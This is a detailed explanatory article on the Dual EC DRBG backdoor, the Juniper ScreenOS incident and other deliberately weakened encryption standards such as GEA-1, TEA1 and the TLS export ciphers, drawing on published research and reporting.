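- Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt by either agency to weaken the algorithm.
- Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST's staff had probably been too hard on themselves.

Lipner based his conclusion on NIST's account of the process, whereas Felten also relied on the leaked documents, which probably explains much of the difference between them. NIST had not formally investigated, and the experts had only about two months. Preneel had not reviewed any internal documents about the standard's development, and the NSA sent nobody to the main meeting. The review is therefore good evidence of how NIST handled the warnings but weak evidence of what the NSA intended.

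The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions, hold open competitions where appropriate, and reject the NSA's advice when necessary. It also wanted NIST to seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it compromised NIST's independence. NIST (2015) responded with a report on how it would improve its approach.

### How strong is the evidence?

The main claims about Dual EC rest on different kinds of evidence:

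| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA supplied Dual EC and its two points | Statements and records from NIST | Documented |
| NIST knew in 2005 that a backdoor was possible | The 2014 review | Documented |
| The NSA stopped Johnson from discussing an openly generated Q | Johnson's 2004 email | Documented, but only in his words |
| The NSA had a programme to influence encryption standards | Leaked document, published in 2013 | Documented, but no algorithm named |
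| The NSA engineered the weakness in Dual EC | *New York Times*, from unpublished memos | Reported |
| The NSA paid RSA $10 million | Reuters, on an unpublished contract | Reported |
| The NSA kept the secret number d | All of the above | Inferred |
| NIST knowingly helped | No direct evidence | Unresolved |

Publishing the secret number d would settle whether a usable backdoor existed, but nobody has done so. The inference that the NSA kept d is still strong. If Johnson described Q correctly, whoever created Q knew d at the time. The NSA had a programme that would have benefited from keeping d, and it rejected an easy way to show that nobody had it. Johnson may have been speaking loosely, or the designers may have followed a routine method for generating keys and then deleted d, but these innocent explanations fit poorly with the newspaper's description of the memos.

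The evidence against NIST is much weaker. Kelsey's notes and his question to Johnson suggest that he didn't understand what he had received. Felten also reported that cryptographers generally believed NIST had neither wanted a trapdoor nor knowingly allowed one.

### Why NIST kept much of its standing

NIST kept its influence after 2013, even though governments and companies abroad had good reason to distrust its standards. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) attribute this to NIST's quick response and its about fifteen years of cooperation with academic cryptographers. They also examine European and private efforts to write standards and conclude that none could replace NIST, which went on to lead the development of post-quantum standards.

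Some readers who commented on Schneier (2022), *On the Subversion of NIST by the NSA*, mostly under pseudonyms, criticized Kostyuk and Landau's article. One compared it to NIST propaganda and asked why NIST had waited more than six years to reconsider the generator. The complaint is fair, because the article's claim that NIST dealt with the algorithm quickly is true only from September 2013 onwards. Kelsey had asked about Q almost nine years earlier.

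Another reader argued that people rely on NIST mainly because it alone can set federal standards, and called this an awful reason to trust anyone. Federal rules force agencies and their suppliers to use NIST's algorithms, so widespread use is poor evidence of trust. But these rules do not bind foreign researchers, who still submit designs to NIST's competitions and look for flaws in other people's. Preneel was among the harshest members of the panel, yet he called NIST's work outstanding in the competitions that chose the encryption standard AES and the hash function SHA-3. Many specialists seem to trust NIST when they can watch it choose an algorithm, and to be much warier when a small committee does the work.

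The claim that nobody could replace NIST is also too strong. One commenter pointed out that Daniel Bernstein, a co-author of the history of Dual EC, has partly filled that role. The current version of TLS supports his ChaCha20 cipher and Poly1305 authenticator, which the IETF adopted without a NIST competition. Still, one person with popular designs can't substitute for an organisation that can spend years comparing dozens of proposals. Kostyuk and Landau themselves doubt that reliance on NIST will last, because America's position abroad is changing and the internet is fragmenting.

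## Could the Dual EC backdoor be used against real products, and who used it?

Anyone who knew the secret number behind Q could have used the Dual EC backdoor against real products, in one case within seconds. Researchers showed this by putting their own Q into commercial software and decrypting its connections. The best evidence of use outside a laboratory concerns Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. In 2012 an intruder replaced the Q in Juniper's firewalls, presumably to read traffic passing through them. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA used the backdoor, or named anyone whose messages the intruder read.

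### Attacks on four TLS libraries

Shumow and Ferguson tested the attack on the generator alone. A working program may reveal fewer bytes than they used, or mix other data into the generator. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues measured how much these differences affect the attack on TLS in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They studied the C and Java versions of RSA's BSAFE library, OpenSSL, and SChannel, the Windows component that handles TLS.

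Like Shumow and Ferguson, the team replaced NIST's Q with one of their own, this time in each library. BSAFE and Windows came without source code, so the researchers had to find the constants in the compiled programs and, in some cases, bypass checks that would have detected the change. They then recorded TLS connections and decrypted them without sending anything to either side. Someone who knew the d for NIST's own points could have attacked BSAFE or SChannel without modifying them, provided that Dual EC was switched on.

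At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends two values unencrypted. The "server random" contains 28 random bytes, two fewer than a full block of Dual EC output. The session ID is often another 32 random bytes. The attacker wants to predict the secret key that the server also generates for the connection.

The times below are the longest each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors. The last column gives the number of Intel Xeon processors needed to bring the average time below one second.

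| Library and attack | Useful bytes visible | Longest time | Processors for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31 to 60 | 2 seconds | 16 |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes | 38,500 |
| SChannel, from the server random | 28 | 63 minutes | 37,100 |
| SChannel, from the session ID | About 30, partly altered | 183 minutes | 106,000 |
| OpenSSL, repaired, after breaking an earlier connection | 32 | 1 second | 3 |
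| OpenSSL, repaired, first connection with known counter | 32 | 83 minutes | 44,200 |

BSAFE for C was an easy target because it saved leftover random bytes for later. Because of a quirk in how it refilled this store, the session ID and server random together always contained one full block and at least one byte of the next. The attacker doesn't know where the block begins, but it has only 30 possible positions, which leaves about a million candidates to test.

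BSAFE for Java built the session ID from 20 bytes copied from the server random and a fixed 12-byte label that identified the library. The session ID therefore contained no fresh randomness, and the attacker saw only 28 of the 32 bytes of an x-coordinate. That left about two billion candidates to try, 65,536 times as many as in the basic attack. With no further output to check them against, the attacker had to compute a secret key from each candidate and see whether it matched the server's public key.

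SChannel is harder to attack because it generates the connection key before the server random, and the backdoor only predicts later outputs. However, SChannel reuses its key for two hours, so an attacker can start from a connection made just before the key changes and compute forward to the new key. An attacker can also start from the session ID, which is generated before the key, but SChannel replaces the number in its first four bytes with the remainder after division by 20,000. That leaves about 215,000 possible original values, in addition to the usual 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits.

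OpenSSL's certified version of Dual EC didn't work. A faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started, and the standard tests missed this because the fault didn't occur in test mode. Perhaps nobody had ever used the generator, although some companies held certificates for private versions and may have fixed the fault themselves.

After the researchers repaired it, OpenSSL revealed a full block in the session ID but mixed additional input into every request: the time, a counter, and the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. The server sends the time in seconds openly, but the attacker has to guess the microseconds, which have about a million possible values, and the process ID, which has up to 32,768. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the work. After breaking one connection, the attacker knows the counter and process ID, so breaking the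 next takes about a second.

None of these attacks depended on the extra step that NIST added in March 2007. SChannel's code calculated that step but, apparently by mistake, never used the result. OpenSSL's 32-byte session ID uses two blocks, so the attacker can follow the state from one block to the next within a single request. If the ID had been 30 bytes long, the attack would have worked only on the 2007 version.

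Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for most of the attacks would cost between $0.00001 and $1 per connection. If a server signed its messages with DSA or ECDSA, two common signature methods, breaking a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which the attacker could then use to impersonate it.

It is much less clear how many servers were vulnerable. Of the four libraries, only the two versions of BSAFE used Dual EC by default. The researchers scanned the internet and received usable replies from 21.8 million servers, 720 of which had the label for the Java version of BSAFE. They found none with the equivalent label for the C version, but that label is off by default, so they could have missed many. About 2.7 million servers showed signs of SChannel, which uses Dual EC only if somebody selects it.

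### Extended Random

The study also described a proposed addition to TLS that would have made the attack easier. In 2008 Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, a contractor, proposed to the IETF that clients and servers be able to exchange up to 65,535 more bytes of random data, an extension they called Extended Random. Their draft said the Defense Department had requested it, on the grounds that nonces, random values meant to be used only once, should be at least twice as long as the security level, or 32 bytes for 128-bit security.

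Extended Random's extra bytes do no harm if the generator is sound. In BSAFE for Java, however, Dual EC would have produced the server random and the extra bytes in a single request, giving the attacker a full block and part of the next. That would have cut the candidates the attacker had to test from about two billion to about 33,000. Extended Random would have mattered much less for BSAFE for C, which already revealed a full block.

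Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) reports no way that the draft increases security, and notes that the Defense Department also paid for it. The group had heard two explanations: the NSA wrongly believed it was improving TLS, or it wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. Ptacek (2015), in *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?*, counts five proposals that would have done the same thing. The IETF adopted none as a standard, though it published one as an experimental document in 2012.

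In 2014 the researchers found code for Extended Random in BSAFE for Java, switched off by a single setting. The extension worked when they changed the setting, but they had no evidence that RSA had ever shipped a version with it on. In an earlier survey, clients requested the extension about once in every 77,000 connections.

Stronger evidence emerged in December 2017, when Google's Chrome browser introduced a draft of TLS 1.3 and some Canon printers stopped responding to the browser. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, traced the fault to BSAFE, which had given Extended Random the number 40, the same number TLS 1.3 used for an essential feature. Chrome's developers bought one of the printers and confirmed the problem.

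Matthew Green, who worked on the 2014 study, had worried that the extension might exist only in a special version for the US government. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, Green (2017) took the printers as evidence against this, since they were ordinary consumer models. He didn't think the NSA was targeting printers. Owners rarely update their printers, so old software remains on them after it has disappeared elsewhere.

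The printers show that RSA's customers shipped working implementations of Extended Random, but not that those printers used Dual EC or that anyone attacked them. The draft doesn't reveal its sponsor's motive either. Green writes that the NSA hired Rescorla to produce a proposal that wouldn't hurt TLS, and didn't tell him why it wanted one. The most suspicious fact is that BSAFE, the only product known to have implemented Extended Random, also used Dual EC by default.

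### How Juniper exposed its firewalls

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls run an operating system called ScreenOS and provide virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between distant offices or between a travelling employee and the office. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, including Rescorla, reconstructed what happened to ScreenOS by reverse-engineering dozens of versions released over nearly a decade. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) presents their findings, which they first published in 2016.

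Juniper added Dual EC in ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, using NIST's P but its own Q. Dual EC was supposed to supply only the starting values for an older generator, ANSI X9.31, and the rest of the system would use that generator's output. An eavesdropper would then have seen no Dual EC output.

A coding error defeated this protection. The main routine was meant to work as follows:

1. Call a second routine, which gets 32 bytes from Dual EC and uses them to restart X9.31.
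2. Set a counter to zero beforehand, then have X9.31 write eight bytes at a time into an output area until the counter reaches 32.

Both routines used the same counter and the same output area. The restarting routine put its 32 bytes from Dual EC in the output area and left the counter at 32. That value meant X9.31 had already finished, so the main routine skipped X9.31 and passed on the Dual EC bytes unchanged. Because ScreenOS restarted X9.31 on every request, X9.31 never produced any output.

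The mistake is hard to see. Checkoway and colleagues say that several experienced researchers suspected a bug in that routine but missed it until Willem Pinckaers spotted it. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS as using the X9.31 generator also did not notice that this generator never ran.

The eavesdropper still needed to see at least 26 bytes from one block of Dual EC's output to recover its state. VPN connections begin with Internet Key Exchange (IKE), a procedure in which each side sends a nonce and both sides agree on a key. Most devices send 20-byte nonces, as ScreenOS did before version 6.2, but Juniper lengthened them to 32 bytes. The researchers knew of no cryptographic benefit from going beyond 20.

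ScreenOS 6.2 also began to generate nonces in advance. Without this feature, a device would generate its secret key before the nonce, and an eavesdropper would need output from an earlier connection to predict the key. ScreenOS instead kept queues of nonces and keys, and filled the nonce queue first. In a simple setup, outputs 1 to 4 became nonces and outputs 5 and 6 became keys. The first connection used output 1 as its nonce and output 5 for its key, so an attacker could compute the key from the nonce. Generating values in advance makes connections faster, but it also let an attacker decrypt many connections without having seen any others.

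| | Before version 6.2 | From version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source for restarting X9.31 | Randomness gathered by the device | Dual EC with Juniper's Q |
| How often X9.31 restarted | Every 10,000 requests | Every request |
| Counter and output area | Separate | Shared between routines |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Nonces generated in advance | No | Yes |

The first four changes were essential to the attack, and the fifth made it practical for someone who saw only one connection. All five appeared in the same release and, as far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made them. Each could have an innocent explanation. The longer nonces, for instance, match the 32 bytes the rewritten generator produced at a time. The changes look suspicious together, but no one can tell from the released software alone why Juniper made them.

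### The intruder's change and Juniper's response

Before August 2012, an intruder made a tiny change to the ScreenOS source code. It replaced the x-coordinate of Q and the expected result of the device's self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Juniper then distributed the altered Q to customers in its official releases. By April 2013, someone had also inserted a password that gave anyone who knew it full control of a firewall.

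In October 2013, after the Snowden leaks, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used its own points and passed the output through X9.31. By then ScreenOS contained the intruder's Q, and the X9.31 step had never run. Juniper also gave no evidence that the secret number behind its original Q was unknown to everyone.

On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" that could let an attacker log in to its firewalls or decrypt VPN connections. Its first repair put Juniper's old Q back and left Dual EC in place. This shut out the intruder but not anyone who might know the secret number for that Q. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

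To test whether decryption worked, the researchers bought a Juniper firewall and installed a modified version of ScreenOS with a Q whose secret number they knew. They set up three kinds of VPN connection, recorded the traffic, and decrypted each connection using only its own recorded packets. One of the three used an older version of IKE with a shared password, and an attacker would also have to know or guess that password. The test proves that the whole chain of weaknesses could be exploited on a real device. It can't show how much traffic the intruder decrypted, because passive decryption leaves no trace on the firewall.

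### Who wanted Dual EC, and who replaced Q?

Juniper has never explained where its own Q came from. In 2016 it told security researcher Andy Isaacson that Dual EC was a "customer requirement", according to a Reuters report that Schneier quotes in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*.

In June 2020, lawmakers led by Senator Ron Wyden sent Juniper eight questions, reproduced in cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020). The lawmakers asked who had generated Q and how, why the nonces had become longer, and why Juniper had left Dual EC out of its application for federal certification. Juniper may have omitted it because certification required the points NIST published, and Juniper used a different Q.

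Juniper Networks (2020) answered none of those questions. In its letter, the company blamed "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and said that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That denial is misleading because Dual EC allowed the intruder to make VPN traffic readable by changing one constant, though it may be true of how the intruder first got into Juniper's network.

Juniper later confirmed that it had added Dual EC at a customer's request, but would not identify the customer or say whether it was a US agency. This account comes from a list of questions that lawmakers sent to the NSA, which the office of Representative Stephen F. Lynch published. The lawmakers asked whether the NSA had requested Dual EC, different points or Extended Random from Juniper. They also asked for a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC that NSA officials had mentioned to Wyden's staff in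 2018. The agency has since said that it can't find the report.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) offers the fullest account. A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the Defense Department had made Dual EC a condition of certain future contracts. Some engineers objected because they knew about the possible backdoor, but Juniper agreed in order to keep a major customer. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

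Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, attributed the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government. It reported that the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012 and soon returned to alter the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper detected intrusions in 2012 and 2014 but took them for attempts to steal trade secrets. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence.

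The account is plausible and draws on several sources, but outsiders can't check the document. At least one date is doubtful. Bloomberg says the hackers added the password in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a version from April 2013. The account also doesn't explain where Juniper's Q came from. If the Defense Department wanted Dual EC because it was a federal standard, it is odd that Juniper used a Q that the certification rules did not allow.

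Evidence that the NSA itself used Dual EC against Juniper's customers is even weaker. Bloomberg cites a leaked 2011 document showing that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had secret ways into at least 13 NetScreen models, and that the NSA knew about them. This makes the firewalls a known target of both agencies, but it doesn't show that either exploited the random number generator.

### Was it really "nobody but us"?

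The mathematics behind Dual EC's NOBUS claim held up at Juniper. As far as anyone knows, the intruder never found the secret behind an existing Q, but installed a new Q whose secret they presumably knew. This gave the intruder the exclusive access that NOBUS is supposed to reserve for the backdoor's creator.

Within two days of Juniper's announcement, the programmer Adam Langley wrote in ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) that, if the NSA was not responsible, an American backdoor effort had laid the groundwork for another attacker. In a 2021 thread, which Alec Muffett's website republished as *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, Green described the attack as "rekeying" the backdoor, which required changing 32 bytes.

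However, Juniper's original Q was not the one the NSA had supplied to NIST. The secret number for NIST's Q would have been useless against ScreenOS, and nobody has shown that anyone knew the number for Juniper's. If Juniper chose its Q honestly, ScreenOS had no usable backdoor before 2012, and the intruder did not take a backdoor from the NSA. Juniper is therefore not a proven case of one country stealing another's backdoor.

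An intruder who can edit source code can sabotage any product, as a defender of NOBUS could point out. The inserted password shows this. It was a much cruder change than the new Q, yet it also went unnoticed for more than two years. But anyone who discovered the password could use it, and each login left a record that the intruder would have to delete. The new Q worked only for whoever knew its secret, left no record on the firewall, and produced output that looked just as random as before. To get the same result from an ordinary generator, the intruder would have had to make much larger changes to the code.

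The Juniper case therefore undermines NOBUS even if the NSA never had access to ScreenOS. Keeping the secret number safe does not protect a product if someone else can replace its constants. Every company that installs such a generator would also have to guard its copy of Q. Juniper, whose customers included the Defense Department, shipped an intruder's Q for more than three years.

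## Which other standards were weakened, and can unexplained constants be trusted?

Designers weakened several other widely used standards, usually to satisfy export rules. In at least two cases, users didn't find out for more than twenty years. Exploiting these weaknesses doesn't require a secret number like the one behind Dual EC's points, so anyone who knew how the algorithm worked could do it. Unexplained constants are harder to judge. The elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 have no known weakness, but outsiders can't check how the NSA chose them.

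The table gives strength in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try.

| Standard or product | Stated strength | Actual strength | Open or covert | Who knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1977 | 56 bits | 56 bits | Key length open, design reasons secret | IBM and the NSA knew the reasons | Academics rediscovered the attack behind them around 1990 |
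| Export options in TLS, 1990s | 40-bit ciphers, 512-bit public keys | As stated | Open | Anyone who read the standard | Public from the start; researchers showed new attacks in 2015 |
| GEA-1, 1998 | 64 bits | 40 bits | Covert | Presumably its designers | Researchers analysed a leaked description in 2021 |
| TEA1, 1990s | 80 bits | 32 bits | Covert to users | Designers, ETSI and radio makers | Researchers extracted it from a radio and published in 2023 |
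| End-to-end encryption in a Sepura radio | 128 bits | 56 bits | Apparently covert to many customers | Its developers, and perhaps some buyers | Researchers extracted it from a radio and published in 2025 |

### DES: a shorter key and stronger tables

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked for an encryption algorithm that federal agencies and businesses could use. IBM submitted a design, the NSA reviewed it in secret, and the bureau issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES has 56-bit keys, much shorter than the 128-bit keys of an earlier IBM cipher. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they compromised.

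Everyone could see that the DES key was short. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the Stanford researchers who had just invented public-key cryptography, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

The S-boxes worried people more. These are eight tables that each replace six bits with four, and much of the cipher's security depends on the numbers in them. IBM and the NSA didn't publish their reasons for choosing those numbers, so critics suspected a backdoor.

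Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, and looks for differences that appear in the output more often than chance would predict. These patterns reveal parts of the key. The technique broke several ciphers, but against DES it needed about 2^47 chosen messages, which made it less practical than trying every key. Biham and Shamir also found that many small changes to the S-boxes made DES much weaker.

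Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained in 1994 that IBM had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack.

Secret influence can therefore strengthen a design, and secrecy alone does not prove bad intent. How much credit the NSA deserves is less clear, since Coppersmith gives IBM most of it. The agency's two known positions, in favor of strong S-boxes and a short key, are also consistent with each other. A cipher with both resists mathematical attacks but not a very large computer, and in 1977 the NSA was better placed than almost anyone to build one. This is the simplest form of the NOBUS idea, and it stopped working once such machines became cheap.

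### GEA-1: how 64 bits became 40

GEA-1 encrypted data between phones and base stations under GPRS, the system that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. SAGE, a group of experts at ETSI, designed the algorithm in 1998 and kept it secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the first full analysis in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), after an anonymous source gave them the algorithm.

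The cipher first scrambles the 64-bit session key and some public values into another 64-bit number, s. It uses s to fill three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. At each step it computes one bit from each register and XORs the three to produce one bit of the keystream. The phone then XORs the keystream with the message.

Registers A and C hold 64 bits between them, but they have only 2^40 possible combined starting states, rather than close to 2^64, because the way the cipher fills them loses 24 bits of s. Examining each register separately doesn't reveal this defect, since A can start in any of 2^31 states and C in any of 2^33.

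An attacker who knows a little of the keystream can exploit this as follows:

1. Compute the output of register B for all of its 2^32 starting states, and store the results in a sorted table.
2. Try each of the 2^40 combined states of A and C, and XOR their output with the known keystream. If the guess is right, the result is what B produced.
3. Look up that result in the table. A match reveals s, and running the first stage backwards from s gives the session key.

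The attack needs 65 known bits of keystream, which an eavesdropper can usually get from predictable packet headers. On four 64-core processors, the researchers built the table in 30 minutes and then needed an average of 25 minutes to recover s. They only had to build the table once, and each key decrypts everything sent in its session.

To test whether this could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues replaced the feedback rules of A and C with random ones of the same kind a million times. The largest loss for those two registers was 9 bits, and each additional lost bit was about four times as rare as the one before. If that pattern continued, a loss of 24 bits, as in GEA-1, would occur less than once in 100 trillion designs. That extrapolation is rough, but even without it, the loss in GEA-1 was far beyond anything in the sample. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers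 GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also presume that the designers hid the weakness intentionally.

The motive is also fairly clear. ETSI's design report required the algorithm to be "generally exportable" but didn't specify a limit. A French decree of 1998 let people use and import encryption without authorisation if trying every key took no more than 2^40 attempts. The match with GEA-1 is suggestive but incomplete, because this exemption didn't cover supply or export, and the decree separately exempted ordinary mobile phones. In Motherboard's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*, an ETSI spokesperson said that the organisation had followed export regulations that limited the cipher's strength.

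That explains why ETSI weakened GEA-1, but not why it told users that the key had 64 bits. It could have set 24 of them to zero and said so. Because it didn't, phone users and perhaps many operators thought their traffic was safer than it was, while a foreign intelligence agency that analysed the cipher could read it. Gregor Leander, one of the researchers, says in *Security With an In-Built Vulnerability*, an interview published by the Bochum research cluster CASA, that nobody knows whether anyone read traffic this way.

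ETSI developed a successor, GEA-2, about a year later, when the rules had eased. It lacks the planted defect, although the researchers found a less practical attack on it. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but all six models the team tested, released between 2016 and 2018, still supported it. They included two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy S9.

No operator in a survey of 100 still chose GEA-1, but phones that still supported it put stronger encryption at risk. An attacker can record a session that uses a better cipher, then use a false base station to replay the network's old authentication message. If the operator relies on the older GSM method of authentication, the phone computes the same session key again. The attacker then switches the phone to GEA-1 and breaks that cipher to recover the key to the recorded session. The phone industry added a certification test for GEA-1 support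 in January 2021, eight years after the ban on GEA-1. ETSI also decided that future phones should not support GEA-2, according to CASA's *A Backdoor in Mobile Phone Encryption From the 90s Still Exists*.

### TEA1: how 80 bits became 32

TETRA is an ETSI standard for the radios that police, emergency services, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. It originally had four encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4. European emergency services use TEA2, and similar organisations elsewhere use TEA3. TEA1 is for general use, which includes critical infrastructure and some police and military forces outside Europe. Few networks use TEA4.

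ETSI gave the algorithms only to approved parties who signed a non-disclosure agreement, and it required manufacturers to protect them against reverse engineering. Researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue extracted three of the four from a Motorola radio (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, *All cops are broadcasting*, 2023).

TEA1's weakness is much cruder than GEA-1's. The cipher first compresses its 80-bit key into a 32-bit register, and the keystream depends on no other secret. An eavesdropper can therefore ignore the key and try all 2^32 possible register values, about 4.3 billion. An ordinary graphics card from 2016 did this in 52 seconds. By repeating the attack on three radio channels, the researchers could also recover the full 80-bit key in about seven more minutes.

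In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, agreed that the reduction was a condition of export. SAGE, which then had government members, designed the algorithm with what he called "some assistance from some government authorities". He said the people running the TETRA project learned of the reduction only when SAGE delivered the finished algorithm. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the radio makers had known and could have advised their customers.

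A developer's account published by Crypto Museum is consistent with this. Philips Crypto, a Dutch company, designed TEA1 for SAGE in 1996 and 1997. The developer says export approval required the reduction, which was part of ETSI's specification and visible to anyone reading the code. This makes a plot inside the design team unlikely, although customers couldn't have seen the reduction because they had no access to the specification.

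Murgatroyd said he could only assume that 32 bits had been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to believe, because a machine as fast as the DES cracker of 1998 would have needed only about a twentieth of a second to try every 32-bit key. Crypto Museum describes how the Midnight Blue researchers answered the claim by running their attack on a laptop from 1998.

### Does an export weakness count as a backdoor?

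ETSI and The Critical Communications Association (TCCA), the TETRA industry's trade body, rejected the word "backdoor" in a joint statement (ETSI, 2023). They said that national security agencies had helped specify the TETRA security standards and that export rules determined the strength of the encryption. In Dark Reading's *TETRA Owner Dismiss Backdoor Claims in Vulnerability Research*, Wouter Bokslag of Midnight Blue replied that intentionally weakening encryption without telling the public seems to be exactly what "backdoor" means.

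Bokslag has the better argument. Export rules were public, but a customer couldn't use them to work out that an 80-bit key had the strength of 32 bits. The designers intended the weakness, the radio contained it, and the user didn't expect it, so it meets Thomas and Francillon's definition of a backdoor. The secret needed to exploit it was the cipher's design, which could not be kept secret for long because every radio contained a copy.

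ETSI's strongest argument is that it had little choice about the strength of the encryption. Murgatroyd said that governments had sometimes refused to let European companies sell TEA3 abroad, which left TEA1 as the alternative. But the rules didn't oblige ETSI to advertise an 80-bit key. Lotus, under similar pressure from the United States, had at least documented what it did. ETSI's customers couldn't judge whether TEA1 was strong enough to protect a pipeline or a railway signal, because they didn't know its key was effectively only 32 bits long.

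### The 2025 findings

In its 2023 statement, ETSI recommended end-to-end encryption as a remedy for TEA1. This adds encryption between the speaker's radio and the listener's to the network's own. Bokslag and his colleagues then extracted one such system from a radio made by Sepura, a British manufacturer, and found that it also had a weakened version. Bokslag (2025) describes an intentional reduction of the key from 128 bits to 56, the strength of DES.

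TCCA, which co-wrote the 2023 statement, had developed this system. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that the reduction was apparently for export reasons and that end customers were not clearly told. Murgatroyd, who was no longer chair by then, said that the supplier and customer choose the algorithm and key length together, and that ETSI neither influences nor knows their choice.

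The finding applies to one variant, so it doesn't show that every TETRA user with end-to-end encryption has a 56-bit key. *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Wired as saying that it isn't clear who uses the weakened version or whether they know it is weakened. A 56-bit key is about 17 million times harder to search for than TEA1's 32-bit key, but a government today could certainly search 2^56 keys. Customers bought this extra layer because they needed more protection than the standard gave them.

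The team also found that an attacker could insert false voice traffic into encrypted channels and replay old text messages. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the affected mechanisms are common in sensitive uses. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* recounts that ETSI decided to publish the ciphers themselves, but only after the researchers had extracted them from a radio.

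### Export options in TLS: FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s, US rules allowed companies to export widely sold encryption software only if it was weak, typically with 40-bit encryption keys and 512-bit public keys. The designers of SSL, the protocol that became TLS, therefore openly added a set of "export" options. The United States relaxed the rules in 2000, but many server operators kept the options because they seemed harmless and removing them might have broken something.

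In 2015 researchers showed that it wasn't harmless. The first attack, FREAK, used 512-bit keys for RSA, a public-key method that is secure only while nobody can factor a large number into its two primes. The attacker has to control the network between browser and server, and proceeds as follows:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for export RSA.
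2. A server that still supports this option sends a temporary 512-bit key.
3. The browser should reject the key, since it never asked for one. Because of a programming error, several major browsers accepted it.
4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, reads the session's secret and hides the change to the original request.

Factoring such a number took about seven hours and cost roughly $100 in rented computing time. That was too slow to do while a user waits, but many servers created one temporary key when they started and kept using it. The attacker could factor that key in advance and then attack every connection until the server restarted.

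Logjam, published two months later, didn't require a bug in the browser's code. It attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides agree on a secret using a public prime number. The server's signed message contains the prime but doesn't indicate whether it belongs to the export option or the normal one. A browser that had asked for normal Diffie-Hellman therefore accepted a 512-bit prime as weak but valid.

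*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), which described the Logjam attack, also identified a larger problem with default primes. Most of the computation needed to break Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse the result against everyone who uses that prime. For one 512-bit prime, this preparation took the researchers a week, after which they could break each connection in about a minute. Of the servers vulnerable to Logjam, 82% used the same prime, largely because the Apache web server shipped with it.

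A similar calculation for a 1024-bit prime would cost far more, but the researchers estimated that a government could afford it. Breaking a single 1024-bit prime would let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second would expose 66% of the VPN servers they surveyed and 26% of servers that used SSH, a protocol for remote logins. They thought leaked NSA documents were consistent with such an attack, but this is an inference, since no document records that the agency had broken a prime.

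The designers of the second prime derived it from the digits of π by a published method, specifically to show that they had planted nothing, so the prime was not suspicious. It became a target because so many products adopted it as a default.

### What a checkable constant looks like

Parameter provenance is a checkable account of how a standard's designers chose its constants. A good account should let an outsider repeat the calculation and show that the designers had little freedom to keep trying until they got the result they wanted.

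Unexplained constants are a risk outside Dual EC too. In *A Kilobit Hidden SNFS Discrete Logarithm Computation* (2016), Fried, Gaudry and colleagues constructed a 1024-bit prime with a hidden mathematical structure that made Diffie-Hellman much easier to break. Anyone who knew the structure could do the preparatory computation in about two months on a university cluster. Nobody knows a practical way to detect it from the prime alone. If a vendor publishes an unexplained prime of this size, its users therefore have to trust that the prime was not built this way.

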